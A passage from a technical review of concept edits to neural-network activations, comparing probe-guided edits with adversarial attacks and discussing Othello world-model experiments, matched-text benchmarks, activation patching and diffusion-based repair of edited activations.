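In the two-unit example, an attack on the output would move the activation along (2, −1), the weights of the downstream layers. A shift of length 1 in that direction, about (0.89, −0.45), raises the output from −2 to 0.24 and changes the label, while the probe's score only goes from −3 to −2.1. The concept edit, also of length 1, had 18% of the attack's effect on the output, which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. In a layer of 256 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/16 in absolute value, so an edit along a direction unrelated to g would have about 6% of the effect. This counts in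 favour of concept edits as evidence. Nobody optimised the edit against g, and random noise disrupts networks far less than optimised perturbations do, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

The difference also means that an edit can fully achieve the intended change in the probe's output and have little other effect. Tucker, Qian and Levy (*What if This Modified That?*, 2021) ran gradient descent on a probe's loss to change the grammatical structure that the probe decoded from a language model's activations. They wanted the edited activations to change the model's predictions too, reasoning that if only the probe's output changed, the probe might be over-interpreting the activations, for example by computing the grammatical structure itself.

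Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much the best directions for reading a concept differ from the best directions for changing a model's behaviour, using three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions between a probe and the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. The probe corrects the mean difference for the way activations vary within each group. They used each direction to read the concept, and also added it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Adding a direction more strongly also has larger side effects, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

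For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But the best probe for truthfulness shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe had about the same effect as the mean difference, and directions between the two had a larger effect. Part of that gain came from using different texts for reading and steering, since it shrank or disappeared when the texts were matched. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was.

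The last row of the table helps to explain this. Even if the concept strongly changes a unit, a probe gives that unit low weight when it also varies a lot for unrelated reasons, because this makes it unreliable for reading the concept. If we measure distance relative to the natural variation of the activations, the smallest edit changes such units more, which offsets their low weight. For the probe that Sadeghi and Becker start from, without the adjustment they need when data are scarce, the smallest edit lies exactly along the mean difference.

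Other, weaker evidence also suggests that a direction can be good for reading but poor for control. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a language model's activations along a probe's weights, or along the gradient of a probe's score, had no consistent effect on its accuracy on new questions. However, the evaluations were small, and pushing along the mean difference didn't help either. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) describes an edit that is guaranteed to put the activation inside the region that a linear probe allows, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the text the model then writes.

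An edit can still be an attack on g even when the objective leaves g out, for three reasons. First, attacks built against one model often work on another, and the probe learned from the same activations as the downstream layers. Second, the concept labels may nearly identify the output, as the species-wide attributes do in the animal data. Third, a user can search for a changed output by hand, for example by trying different concept values until "grizzly" becomes "polar bear", even though each run of the optimiser targets only the probe.

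### Searching concept directions for a new output

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, do include the network's output in the objective. Their method explains why a network misclassified an image. In their example, a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, and the explanation is that the image would need more stripes and fewer polka dots to be classified correctly.

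They collected about 100 images with and 100 without each of 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blurriness. For each concept they trained a linear classifier on the activations just before the network's last layer, and they kept the 168 concepts that the classifiers could recognise at least 70% of the time. Each classifier supplies a direction, and C is the list of all of them. The search chooses how much of each concept to add, in a list of scores v, by minimising

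L(y, g(z + vC)) + α‖v‖₁ + β‖v‖₂,

where y is the correct label. The first term makes the network give the correct label, and the other two keep the scores small and mostly zero. There are also limits on v. The search can't add a concept that the image already contains or remove one that it lacks, and it can't add more of a concept than the most extreme training example had. Without these limits, a method could blame a missing bed for an error on a photograph that has a bed in it.

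Abid and colleagues' method is closer to an ordinary attack than Laguna and colleagues' procedure is, because it searches for any change that alters the label. Unlike an ordinary attack, it can move only along named directions. In Laguna and colleagues' procedure, the user chooses the concepts, and we learn from whether the label changes. Abid and colleagues' search aims to change the label, so we learn from which concepts it selects.

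Abid and colleagues tested whether the method picks the right concepts by planting a concept in the training data of 20 networks. Each network was trained to recognise five kinds of animal, and one animal always appeared with a particular concept. For example, one network's training photographs showed dogs only in snow. They then collected photographs that the network got wrong, such as dogs without snow, and checked whether the planted concept was among the top three in the explanation. It was in 95% of cases on average, compared with only 4% when they ran the same search on the same images for a network trained on ordinary photographs. If adding "snow" exploited a general weakness of image classifiers, the ordinary network should have had that weakness too.

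The design made the task easier in one respect, because only the network's last layer, which is linear, comes after the edited activation. Adding a unit of snow therefore changes the score for "dog" by the same amount in every image, and a large edit can't activate a hidden pathway. An edit in the middle of a network could, because many nonlinear layers come after it.

The medical results have weaker support, because nobody knew the true cause of each error. A network that had learned to detect collapsed lungs from frontal X-rays made mistakes on X-rays taken from the side. In all 150 mistakes that Abid and colleagues sampled, the search ranked "lateral view" first among the concepts to remove. A cardiologist found this plausible.

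### What edits did to ordinary networks

Laguna and colleagues tested their edits on networks trained without concept labels. They set random subsets of the concepts to their true values and checked whether the networks then separated the classes better. They used λ = 0.8 without tuning it and chose linear probes except when comparing probe types.

On synthetic data where 30 concepts fully determined the label, the edits improved predictions, though far less than in a concept bottleneck model. They also helped when the label depended on 90 further concepts that the researchers withheld. The edits improved predictions on the animal photographs too, although the networks were already nearly perfect at ranking the right species first.

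They had no benefit on chest X-rays in either of two large collections from different hospitals. The network had to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 specific entries from the radiologist's report, such as fracture or pneumonia. These concepts were certainly informative, since an X-ray that shows a fracture also shows a finding. The probes also ranked examples at least as well as they did on the synthetic data. Their average score for telling positive from negative examples was 0.743 on one of the X-ray collections and 0.716 on the synthetic data, where 0.5 is chance.

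Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray networks may not rely as strongly on these concepts. But the networks might instead use the concepts along directions that the probes missed, as the language models did with truthfulness. The failed edits fit both explanations. Training the downstream layers on edited activations made the edits work, but it also changed the network under study.

A higher λ increased the gains on both the synthetic and animal data, and on the synthetic data it also moved activations visibly away from the natural ones. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of activations and ignores their lengths, weakened the edits on both data sets. On the animal data, it turned the gain into a slight loss by one measure. Probes with a hidden layer produced larger gains than linear probes on both data sets.

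### A better reading or a stronger attack?

The larger gains with nonlinear probes could mean that the networks store the concepts nonlinearly. A linear probe would then find only part of the concept, and an edit guided by a nonlinear probe would change more of it. Davies and colleagues propose testing for this by attacking linear and nonlinear probes and comparing the effects on the model. But a nonlinear probe can also learn more features that are only correlated with the concept, and its gradient can change direction during the search. Both give the search more ways to move the activation, including ways that affect g for reasons unrelated to the concept. So we can't tell from a larger effect alone which explanation is right.

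The improvement in predictions matters because the correct label isn't in the objective, and an edit that only disrupted the downstream layers should make their predictions worse. Some information about the correct answer must therefore have reached g through the edit. On the animal data, though, that information could have been the species itself, since the true attributes identify it.

A fairer comparison would use edits of the same size for both kinds of probe. Laguna and colleagues' setting for λ doesn't do this, because it fixes the penalty on distance and lets the probe determine how far the activation moves. Sadeghi and Becker come closer by matching the disturbance on unrelated text, and they also include a random direction. In one experiment they pushed three models towards "unknown" while the models answered obscure factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently,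 the push turned an additional 44%, 30% and 18% into "I don't know". A random push that disturbed unrelated text equally did so for 7%, 9% and 1%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the direction, but some of these answers would have changed with any push.

Laguna and colleagues say that for an edit to be meaningful, the activations must correlate with the concepts, and it must be possible to train a probe to predict them accurately. Otherwise, they write, the edited activations and the new predictions are "likely to be spurious". This condition seems necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because it concerns only the activations and the probe. Emneby and colleagues' small transformer met it, yet the edits did almost nothing. The two-unit network could meet it perfectly, and whether its output rose or fell would still depend on how we measured distance.

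## What makes the output wrong when no input produced the activation?

Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example requires a true label, which an edited activation may not have. The downstream layers compute a label g(z′) from the edited activation z′. But there may be no photograph x′ with h(x′) = z′, and if there is one, nobody has seen it.

If most edited activations lack a true label, almost no concept edit can be adversarial under this definition, however oddly the network responds. Judging the new output right or wrong therefore requires a substitute for the true label.

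### Substitutes for the true label

The easiest substitute for a correct answer is the label of the original photograph. This works as long as the edit only corrects mistaken probe readings, because the right answer doesn't change. It doesn't work when the edit sets a concept to a value that the photograph doesn't have, because the right answer may then be different.

One option for such edits is a matched input, a real input that differs from the original only in the edited concept. If the edit removes a fracture from an X-ray's activation, the matched input could be an X-ray of the same patient taken the week before the fracture, which a radiologist could label. Such pairs are rare, and for some concepts they can't exist. In the animal photographs that Laguna and colleagues used, every grizzly counts as fierce, so the collection can't contain a less fierce one. It is also unclear what "only"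 rules out. A fracture often comes with swelling, and someone has to decide whether the matched X-ray should keep the swelling.

Another option is to work out the label from the new value of the edited concept and the old values of all the others. This requires a rule for getting from concepts to labels. The chest X-rays have part of such a rule, since an X-ray with a fracture shows a finding whatever else is in it. The animal data have only a table of 50 species with 85 yes-or-no attributes each. Those attributes allow about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, of which at most 50 belong to a species in the table, so changing one value will usually produce a combination that matches none of them. Someone could choose the species with the most similar attributes, but the label would then depend on the measure of similarity.

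Another standard is the output the network usually gives on natural activations that carry the requested values. This standard requires no facts about the animals, so it suits people who want to explain the network rather than correct it. One of Abid and colleagues' networks saw dogs only in snow during training. If it learned to treat snow as a sign of a dog, adding snow to the activation for another animal should push the output towards "dog". If the edit left the label unchanged, the label would be correct for the animal, but the edit would misrepresent how the network uses snow.

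The usual output is a poor guide when natural activations with the requested value differ in other ways. In the earlier layer with two units, the probe reads the sum of the two numbers and the output is the first minus the second. The smallest edit that raises the reading from 2 to 4 gives the activation (2, 2) and an output of 0. If every real input with a reading of 4 produces (3, 1), the usual output is 2, and the edited output is wrong. If half of those inputs produce (3, 1) and the other half (1, 3), the average output is 0. The edited output then looks right, although the network never gives it for a real input with that reading. If no natural activation has the requested combination of values, there is no usual output.

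### The grizzly that became a polar bear

In Laguna and colleagues' procedure, the values c′ that a user enters can be the true ones or simply what the user believes. The researchers use "correction" for changing "otter" to "grizzly bear" and "steering" for changing a correct "grizzly bear" label to "polar bear", which they describe as manipulating the model into a wrong prediction. The two edits differ in whether the entered values are true of the photograph.

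"Polar bear" is wrong for the photograph, but it is the right label for the stated values if they fit a polar bear better than a grizzly. It also matches the network's usual output if photographs with similar probe readings normally get that label. By both standards, the network would have been wrong to keep answering "grizzly bear" despite the edit.

The choice of standard also affects the scores. Intervenability compares the output after the edit with the label of the original input. Suppose that label is "grizzly bear" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.1 afterwards. The prediction loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 2.30, so the edit contributes −2.2 to the average. A network whose output never responded to edits would contribute 0 and score better. Comparing with the original label is appropriate when the entered values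 are true, as they usually are in practice, but it makes the score meaningless as a test of how a network responds to false ones.

False values are still the more demanding test. Laguna and colleagues point out that if the activation already carries the concepts almost perfectly, supplying the true values shouldn't change the loss much, so a network can depend heavily on a concept and still show little benefit. If the network depends on the concept, false values should move its output away from the correct label and towards a specific different one. The photograph's own label is therefore the wrong standard for finding out what a network does with a concept, though it is the right one for a hospital that wants to know what happens when a doctor enters a mistaken finding.

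### Othello boards that no game can reach

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal in any position, so they can be used to check a model's output. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) used them to test edits to a small language model that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line, and trapped discs change colour. The model was trained on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. It received no information about the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

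A probe with one hidden layer could predict the contents of each tile from the model's activations, with an error of 1.7% at the best layer. To change a disc from white to black, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified the tile as black, then used the model to predict the next move. They had to repeat the adjustment at every later layer because the layer after the first edit tended to restore the original colour.

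Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves in that list and any legal moves missing from it. They made 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 to boards that it can't. Errors averaged 0.12 per board for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the unedited predictions. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means about six illegal moves per hundred boards.

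The model's only input is a list of moves, and no legal list leads to an unreachable board, but such a board still has a set of legal moves. *MetaOthello* (2026), which defines a family of Othello-like games, makes this explicit with a rule for legal moves that covers every way of assigning white, black or empty to the 64 tiles. An activation that corresponds to no possible input can therefore have a right answer, as long as the concepts fully determine it. Tile colours and whose turn it is determine the answer in Othello, but attributes like "fierce" and "muscle" don't determine it for animals.

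Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, checked whether the result holds for other rules. They trained the same kind of model on standard Othello and on three simpler games. In two of the simpler games, a player may put a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and in two, discs never change colour. They flipped one disc using edits guided by a linear probe, edits guided by a nonlinear probe, or an "inverse map", a small network trained to compute an activation directly from a board. They then scored the model's prediction on the tiles whose legality changed, from −1 if it still matched the original board to +1 if it matched the edited one.

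| Game | Edited board | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | Reachable | +0.79 | +0.84 | +0.83 |
| Standard Othello | Unreachable | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.79 |
| Easier placement | Reachable | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.78 |
| Easier placement | Unreachable | +0.35 | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Easier placement, fixed colours | Unreachable | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, fixed colours | Unreachable | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

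In standard Othello, whether a game could reach the edited board made almost no difference. In the games with fixed colours, a single flip always produces an unreachable board, and every method failed. Unreachability alone doesn't explain these failures, because the inverse map scored +0.86 on single flips in the game with easier placement and fixed colours when Brodjian and colleagues trained it only on the turn of the edit. Those boards were still unreachable.

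The last row of the table is a harder case for any definition of error. With standard placement and fixed colours, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each tile receives the same colour in every game. The rules still determine the legal moves after someone switches a disc from white to black. But no training game contains the switched disc, so a model can predict perfectly without representing colour separately from position. Probes read the colours without error, even on a model with random weights. The output after the edit is wrong under the researchers' rules, but nothing in the training data favours those rules over others that give different answers for the switched disc. The model more likely has no separate representation of colour for the edit to change, so it would be odd to call this an adversarial weakness of the downstream layers.

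### Texts that differ in one concept

Reviews, medical posts and job applications don't follow fixed rules, so researchers have instead created matched inputs. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, while everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the rewrites the majority found that the aspect had its intended value.

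The pairs let us compare a concept's effect on people's ratings with its effect on a network's. When the food went from bad to good, people's ratings rose by 1.84 stars on average, and the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model fine-tuned for the task, rose by 1.90. For service, people's ratings rose by 0.98 and BERT's by 1.42. If an edit to BERT's activations changed service from bad to good and raised the predicted rating by 0.98, it would match the change in people's ratings but understate how much BERT relies on service.

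Abraham and colleagues therefore use the network's own outputs as the standard. For a review x, its rewritten version x′ and a network N, the effect of the concept is N(x′) − N(x). A method's error is the average distance between its estimate of this effect and the measured one. One method they tested, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), edits activations by repeatedly training linear classifiers to detect a concept and removing the directions they use. It can therefore imitate a review that doesn't mention the food, but not one that praises it.

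On BERT, INLP tied for the best score when only the direction of the effect counted, but not when its size counted too. A much simpler baseline, which looked for another original review that seemed to have the desired aspects and used the network's output on it, did best on both measures. This is close to using the network's usual output as a substitute for a matched input. The baseline's success suggests that this can work well, at least for short reviews with only four concepts.

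Activation edits did worse in more recent work. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of texts from an explicit causal model, which specifies how each concept depends on others. They drew a set of concept values and had GPT-4o write a text from them. For the matched text, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write again with the same author profile and template. They tested LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about a concept from the activations, on posts describing symptoms to a medical forum. Its average error was 0.65. The best method on the same data had an error of 0.36 and again used matching, this time with similar texts from a separate set that GPT-4o had written in the same way.

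Toker and colleagues also checked how well each method ranked two concept changes by the size of their effect on each output. LEACE's rankings matched the measured effects 46% of the time, about chance, and the best method's matched 75% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because the best method's average includes GPT-4o, which LEACE's leaves out because the model's activations weren't available for editing.

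These pairs measure a slightly different effect from the restaurant review pairs. In the job-application texts that Toker and colleagues generated, gender influences an applicant's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the education. The crowdworkers who rewrote reviews, by contrast, had to leave everything else unchanged. A concept edit meant to change only gender would miss the part of the effect that runs through education, so it could score badly even if it worked as intended.

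The choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. Earlier researchers found that counterfactual texts written by language models predicted the effects in the restaurant data better than matching did, but on the new data matching was better. Toker and colleagues suspect that the language models did well on the restaurant reviews by imitating how people edit text.

There are many ways to write that a patient is a woman, and a network may respond differently to each. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that "the effect of gender" is therefore not a single well-defined quantity, and measures whether changing the concept has more effect than harmless rewording. The same comparison would be useful for activation edits. If rewording a review changes the output as much as changing what it says about the food, an edit that fails to reproduce the difference between two texts may not have missed anything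 important.

Pairs can also supply the edit itself. In the benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), researchers run the model on a second input and copy a component's value from that run, instead of searching for a new activation. They then check whether the output changes as a causal model of the task predicts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test for edits along concept directions, where replacing one concept with its partner should make the partner's answer more likely.

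*MUtE* (2026) compares texts recovered from the edited activations instead of comparing outputs. Its method changes the gender in a vector that represents a short biography, and a separate model turns the vector back into text. The paper compares this text with a biography in which a fixed rule has swapped the gendered words. Since turning vectors into text introduces errors, it also includes texts recovered from the vectors of the swapped biographies in the comparison. The edits changed the gender more often than simpler linear edits did, but the recovered texts shared fewer words with the originals.

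### Why a correct output is not proof

Even with a good standard, an edit can produce the correct output for the wrong reason. An edit that pushes the activation directly towards "polar bear" gives the same label as one that changes the animal's attributes and leaves the network to compute the label from them. Checking only which of 50 labels comes out can't distinguish the two. Othello provides a stricter test, because flipping a single disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, and the prediction has to change for all of them.

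The Othello experiment left open whether the edits worked by changing the output directly, because Li and colleagues kept editing through the last layer, whose activation feeds straight into the prediction. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that such repeated edits are justified because a model may build up the board over several layers while already using it. For standard Othello, later results from Brodjian and colleagues largely remove the doubt. Their linear-probe edit changed the activation only once, and it worked best in the middle of the network and failed near the end. We would expect the opposite pattern if the edit worked by changing the output directly.

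A stronger test changes what the network has to do with the edited value. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a language model to follow a hidden yes-or-no value through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then flipped the value in the activations, left the written text unchanged, and gave the model its next move. The model's next value was correct for the flipped value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they kept the edit and changed the move, the answer changed to match, which wouldn't happen if the edit had simply inserted an answer.

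Shih and colleagues also tried a common steering method on the first version of the task. It adds a fixed vector, built from the average activity of selected parts of the model on examples of the task. It produced the target answer in 64% of new cases, not far below the original edit's 80%. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay along the directions the original edit had used.

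## How far do edits leave the natural activations, and can they be kept close?

An edit can produce exactly the probe reading a user asked for and still result in an activation that the network would almost never compute from a real input. Keeping the edit small doesn't prevent this, as a made-up two-unit example shows.

### A short edit that lands far from both classes

Suppose half of all inputs have a concept and half lack it. The activations of two hidden units follow a Gaussian distribution centered at (0, 0) for inputs without the concept and one centered at (20, 0.2) for inputs with it. Within each class, the two units vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 (standard deviation 10) and the second with a variance of 1 (standard deviation 1).

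The best linear probe weights each unit by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. The weight is 20/100 = 0.2 for the first unit and 0.2/1 = 0.2 for the second. Because the weights are equal, the score simplifies to z₁ + z₂. The second unit is a poor guide to the concept, since its class means differ by only a fifth of its standard deviation. It still gets as much weight as the first because a change of 1 is a large change for that unit, a full standard deviation.

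Suppose we edit the activation (0, 0) to give it the same score as the mean of the second class, 20.2. The shortest edit splits the change evenly and gives (10.1, 10.1). Its straight-line length is 14.3, shorter than the distance of 20 between the class means. But fewer than one real input in 10²² would give the second unit a value as high as 10.1. The edited activation is about ten standard deviations from the mean of the class it was meant to join, and about as far from the mean of its original class.

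The remedy in this case is to measure distance in standard deviations, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, the squared length of a shift δ is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The smallest shift that changes the score by m is then

δ = m · Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Here w = (1, 1), m = 20.2, Σw = (100, 1) and wᵀΣw = 101. The shift is (20, 0.2), which equals the true difference between the means.

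| Edit | Straight-line length | Length in standard deviations | Standard deviations from the second class's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10.1, 10.1) | 14.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| (20, 0.2) | 20.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The match is expected because the best probe's weights are the mean difference multiplied by Σ⁻¹, so multiplying them by Σ recovers the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's smallest edit lay along the mean difference for the same reason.

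The result assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Researchers also have to estimate Σ, which has 32,896 distinct entries in a layer of 256 units. Standard deviations also poorly describe a distribution with a hole in it. If natural activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, but its Mahalanobis distance is zero, so it counts as the most typical point.

### Drift in probe-guided edits

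Laguna and colleagues search for an edited activation that matches the requested concept values and stays close to the original activation. A larger weight λ gives more priority to matching the concept values. They plotted a batch of activations from their synthetic data before and after editing, using the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations vary most. The edited activations mostly stayed among the natural ones with λ = 0.2, but many lay outside with λ = 0.4.

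The gains grew with λ, so the edits that worked best did not stay close to the natural activations. The main synthetic results use λ = 0.8, twice the weight at which the edited activations had already visibly moved away from the natural ones. Laguna and colleagues recommend tuning λ if the edited activations need to be plausible.

They published this kind of plot only for the synthetic data, and a value of λ doesn't carry over from one network to another. To see why, take one yes-or-no concept, a linear probe with weights w, and the usual cross-entropy loss. When the probe gives the concept a probability of p, moving the activation a short way along w lowers the loss by ‖w‖(1 − p) per unit of distance. The search stops when λ times this gain falls to the cost of the distance, which happens at

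p = 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖).

If ‖w‖ is 10 and the starting probability is 0.1, the search with λ = 0.2 moves the activation by 0.22 and raises the probability to 0.5. With λ = 0.4, it moves the activation by 0.33 and raises the probability to 0.75. With λ = 0.8, it moves the activation by 0.41 and raises the probability to 0.875. If ‖w‖ were 1, none of these settings would move the activation.

Two principal components also show only part of a layer with 256 units. In the Gaussian example, a plot along the direction of greatest variance would put the edited activation at 10.1, halfway between the two class means, where it would look ordinary. The plot for λ = 0.4 is therefore good evidence that the edited activations moved away from the natural ones, but the plot for λ = 0.2 is weak evidence that they stayed close.

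Cosine distance, which weakened the edits on both data sets, ignores the lengths of activations. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, where the probe's output is the sum of the units, the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (20, 20) are all at a cosine distance of zero from each other. A search could therefore raise the probe's output from 2 to 40 without penalty. Laguna and colleagues suspect that the right distance depends on how the particular network arranges its activations.

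### Swapping parts of real activations

Many researchers avoid optimisation and copy part of an activation from another real input, a technique called activation patching. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that the patched activation is usually not a natural one, even though every number in it comes from a natural activation.

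Their simplest case is a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r in a layer with two units. Measured from the disc's centre, one natural activation lies at the right edge, (r, 0), and another at the top edge, (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the right-edge activation and the second from the top-edge activation gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural activations.

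The general theorem states that, in any number of dimensions, patching always stays inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its units take separately. The proof builds an arbitrary combination one unit at a time. It starts with an activation in the set that has the desired value for the first unit, then copies in the second unit's value from another activation in the set that has it, and continues through all the units. If no patch leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it. A convex set, meaning one without holes or dents, can meet this condition only if it is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. The same reasoning applies to patches along learned directions, since these are coordinates in a different set of axes.

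The theorem guarantees that some patches leave the set, but not how many. If natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, a patch between two random ones leaves it about 9% of the time. If they lie only on the circle around its edge, almost every patch leaves the circle. The theorem also requires a set with a definite boundary, which a Gaussian distribution lacks. Under a Gaussian, any patched activation is possible, but some are less likely than others. The risk then comes from correlation between units. If two units normally rise and fall together, a patch can pair a high value of one with a low value of the other.

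Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones. The first adds the average difference in activations between two conditions to an activation. They tested it in 100 contexts at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each one as a sum of a few learned directions. They applied it to 2,000 activations from one layer of the same model. The third, distributed alignment search, learns new axes for the activation so that one group of coordinates holds one variable of a proposed algorithm, then copies that group from one activation to another. They examined 1,000 such edits in a 7-billion-parameter model.

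The activations produced by each method were compared with the natural ones it was supposed to imitate, mainly using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to travel to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The sparse autoencoder is the most surprising case, because rebuilding the activations shifted them without any concept being changed.

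These comparisons used whole sets of activations, which can show problems that aren't visible in any single activation. For example, if an edit gives every activation the same probe score, each may look ordinary, but natural activations with the concept have a range of scores. Grant and colleagues note that the methods they tested often change the output as intended, and they do not treat divergence as proof that the methods are invalid. Whether divergence does harm depends on how the downstream layers respond.

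### Training edits to resemble natural activations

One way to keep edits close is to penalise their distance from natural activations that already have the intended values. Grant and colleagues do this for distributed alignment search. Suppose an edit should produce an activation with the value u for one variable and w for another. They collect natural activations that have both values and average them. The average is the target, h*, and the penalty on the edited activation z′ is

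½‖z′ − h*‖² − ½cos(z′, h*).

The counterfactual latent loss has two terms. The first grows with the distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The loss affects which axes the method learns rather than repairing edits one by one, and all later edits use those axes.

The penalty is useful here because distributed alignment search normally learns its axes from the network's output, adjusting them until copying a group of coordinates makes the network give the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. That objective doesn't reward keeping activations natural, so the method is closer to an ordinary adversarial attack than a probe-guided edit is. When Grant and colleagues added a small amount of the penalty in the 7-billion-parameter model, the edited activations moved closer to the natural ones, and the edits produced the predicted answers at least as often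 as before.

They also tested whether the counterfactual latent loss could replace the network's output altogether when learning the axes. They made artificial activations with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. They applied the loss only to the directions that carried the two features. Axes learned from the network's output gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the features, and edits along them produced the predicted class 99.7% of the time. Axes learned from the loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and a success rate of 99.88%. The second success rate is more informative because the method learned those axes without using the network's output, so it was not optimised to produce the correct classes.

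Edits that stayed closer to the natural activations also carried over better to new data. Grant and colleagues divided classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group, learned axes on one and tested them on the other. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. But the effect was modest. On the fitted line, reducing divergence by 0.025, as in the first experiment, corresponds to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point.

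The main drawback is that this requires natural activations for every combination of values that an edit might set. In the language-model task the variables were continuous, so the data contained few exact matches, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a matching input for each edit. For some edits no match can exist, as with a grizzly that isn't fierce or an Othello board that legal play can't reach.

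Pulling the whole edited activation towards an average can also erase details unrelated to the concept, because averaging removes the differences between individual activations. Restricting the loss to the relevant directions, as in the artificial data, avoids most of this. The average itself can be unnatural if the activations with the intended values lie on a strongly curved line, because their average then lies off the line.

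### Repairing an edit with a diffusion model

Another approach is to make the edit first and then repair the result. Researchers already use diffusion models to keep altered images realistic, and Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to hidden layers in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layer of each of two Llama language models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

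During training, they mix a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

The diffusion model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation z₀ to the noise ε. Following its predictions backwards turns noise into an activation. To repair an edit, Luo and colleagues first rescale the edited activation so that every unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then mix it with noise in equal parts (t = 0.5), remove the noise in 20 steps, and undo the rescaling. A higher t allows larger corrections but preserves less of the edited activation.

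Luo and colleagues compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, which here measures how much two sets differ in their means and covariances. For the smaller language model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. Two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. For the larger language model, the distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the diffusion model's relative advantage over the autoencoder was much smaller. The measure also cannot detect the kind of problem that the ring illustrates, because a ring and a filled disc can have the same mean and covariance.

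A repair should change an activation very little if it is already natural. Luo and colleagues checked this by running unedited activations from the 8-billion-parameter model through the same repair process. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder.

The repairs improved strongly steered text. Luo and colleagues pushed activations along 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, and another language model judged how fluent the text was and how well it matched each direction's description. At equal fluency, the repaired activations produced text that matched the descriptions better. They also steered a model towards an "evil" personality. A push of strength 3 with a repair gave text as fluent as a push of strength 2 without one, but both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency and rambled. The benefit was greatest when the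 steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, and many concept edits are much shorter than that.

The Gaussian example shows why a repair may be incomplete. After rescaling, the second unit has a standard deviation of 1, and the edit has moved it about ten standard deviations from its mean. Even if the diffusion model has learned the distribution perfectly, a repair with t = 0.5 keeps 71% of that deviation on average, which leaves the unit about seven standard deviations from the mean. A repair with t = 0.8 leaves it about 2.4 away, but also keeps only 24% of the deviation in any other feature that varies as widely, including the features that distinguished the original input.

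The repair works much better when natural activations, after rescaling, vary much less in some directions than in others. If they vary only a tenth as much in one direction as in the rest, a repair with t = 0.5 reduces a deviation of ten standard deviations to about one. Activations vary this unevenly when units are strongly correlated, as they usually are in a real network.

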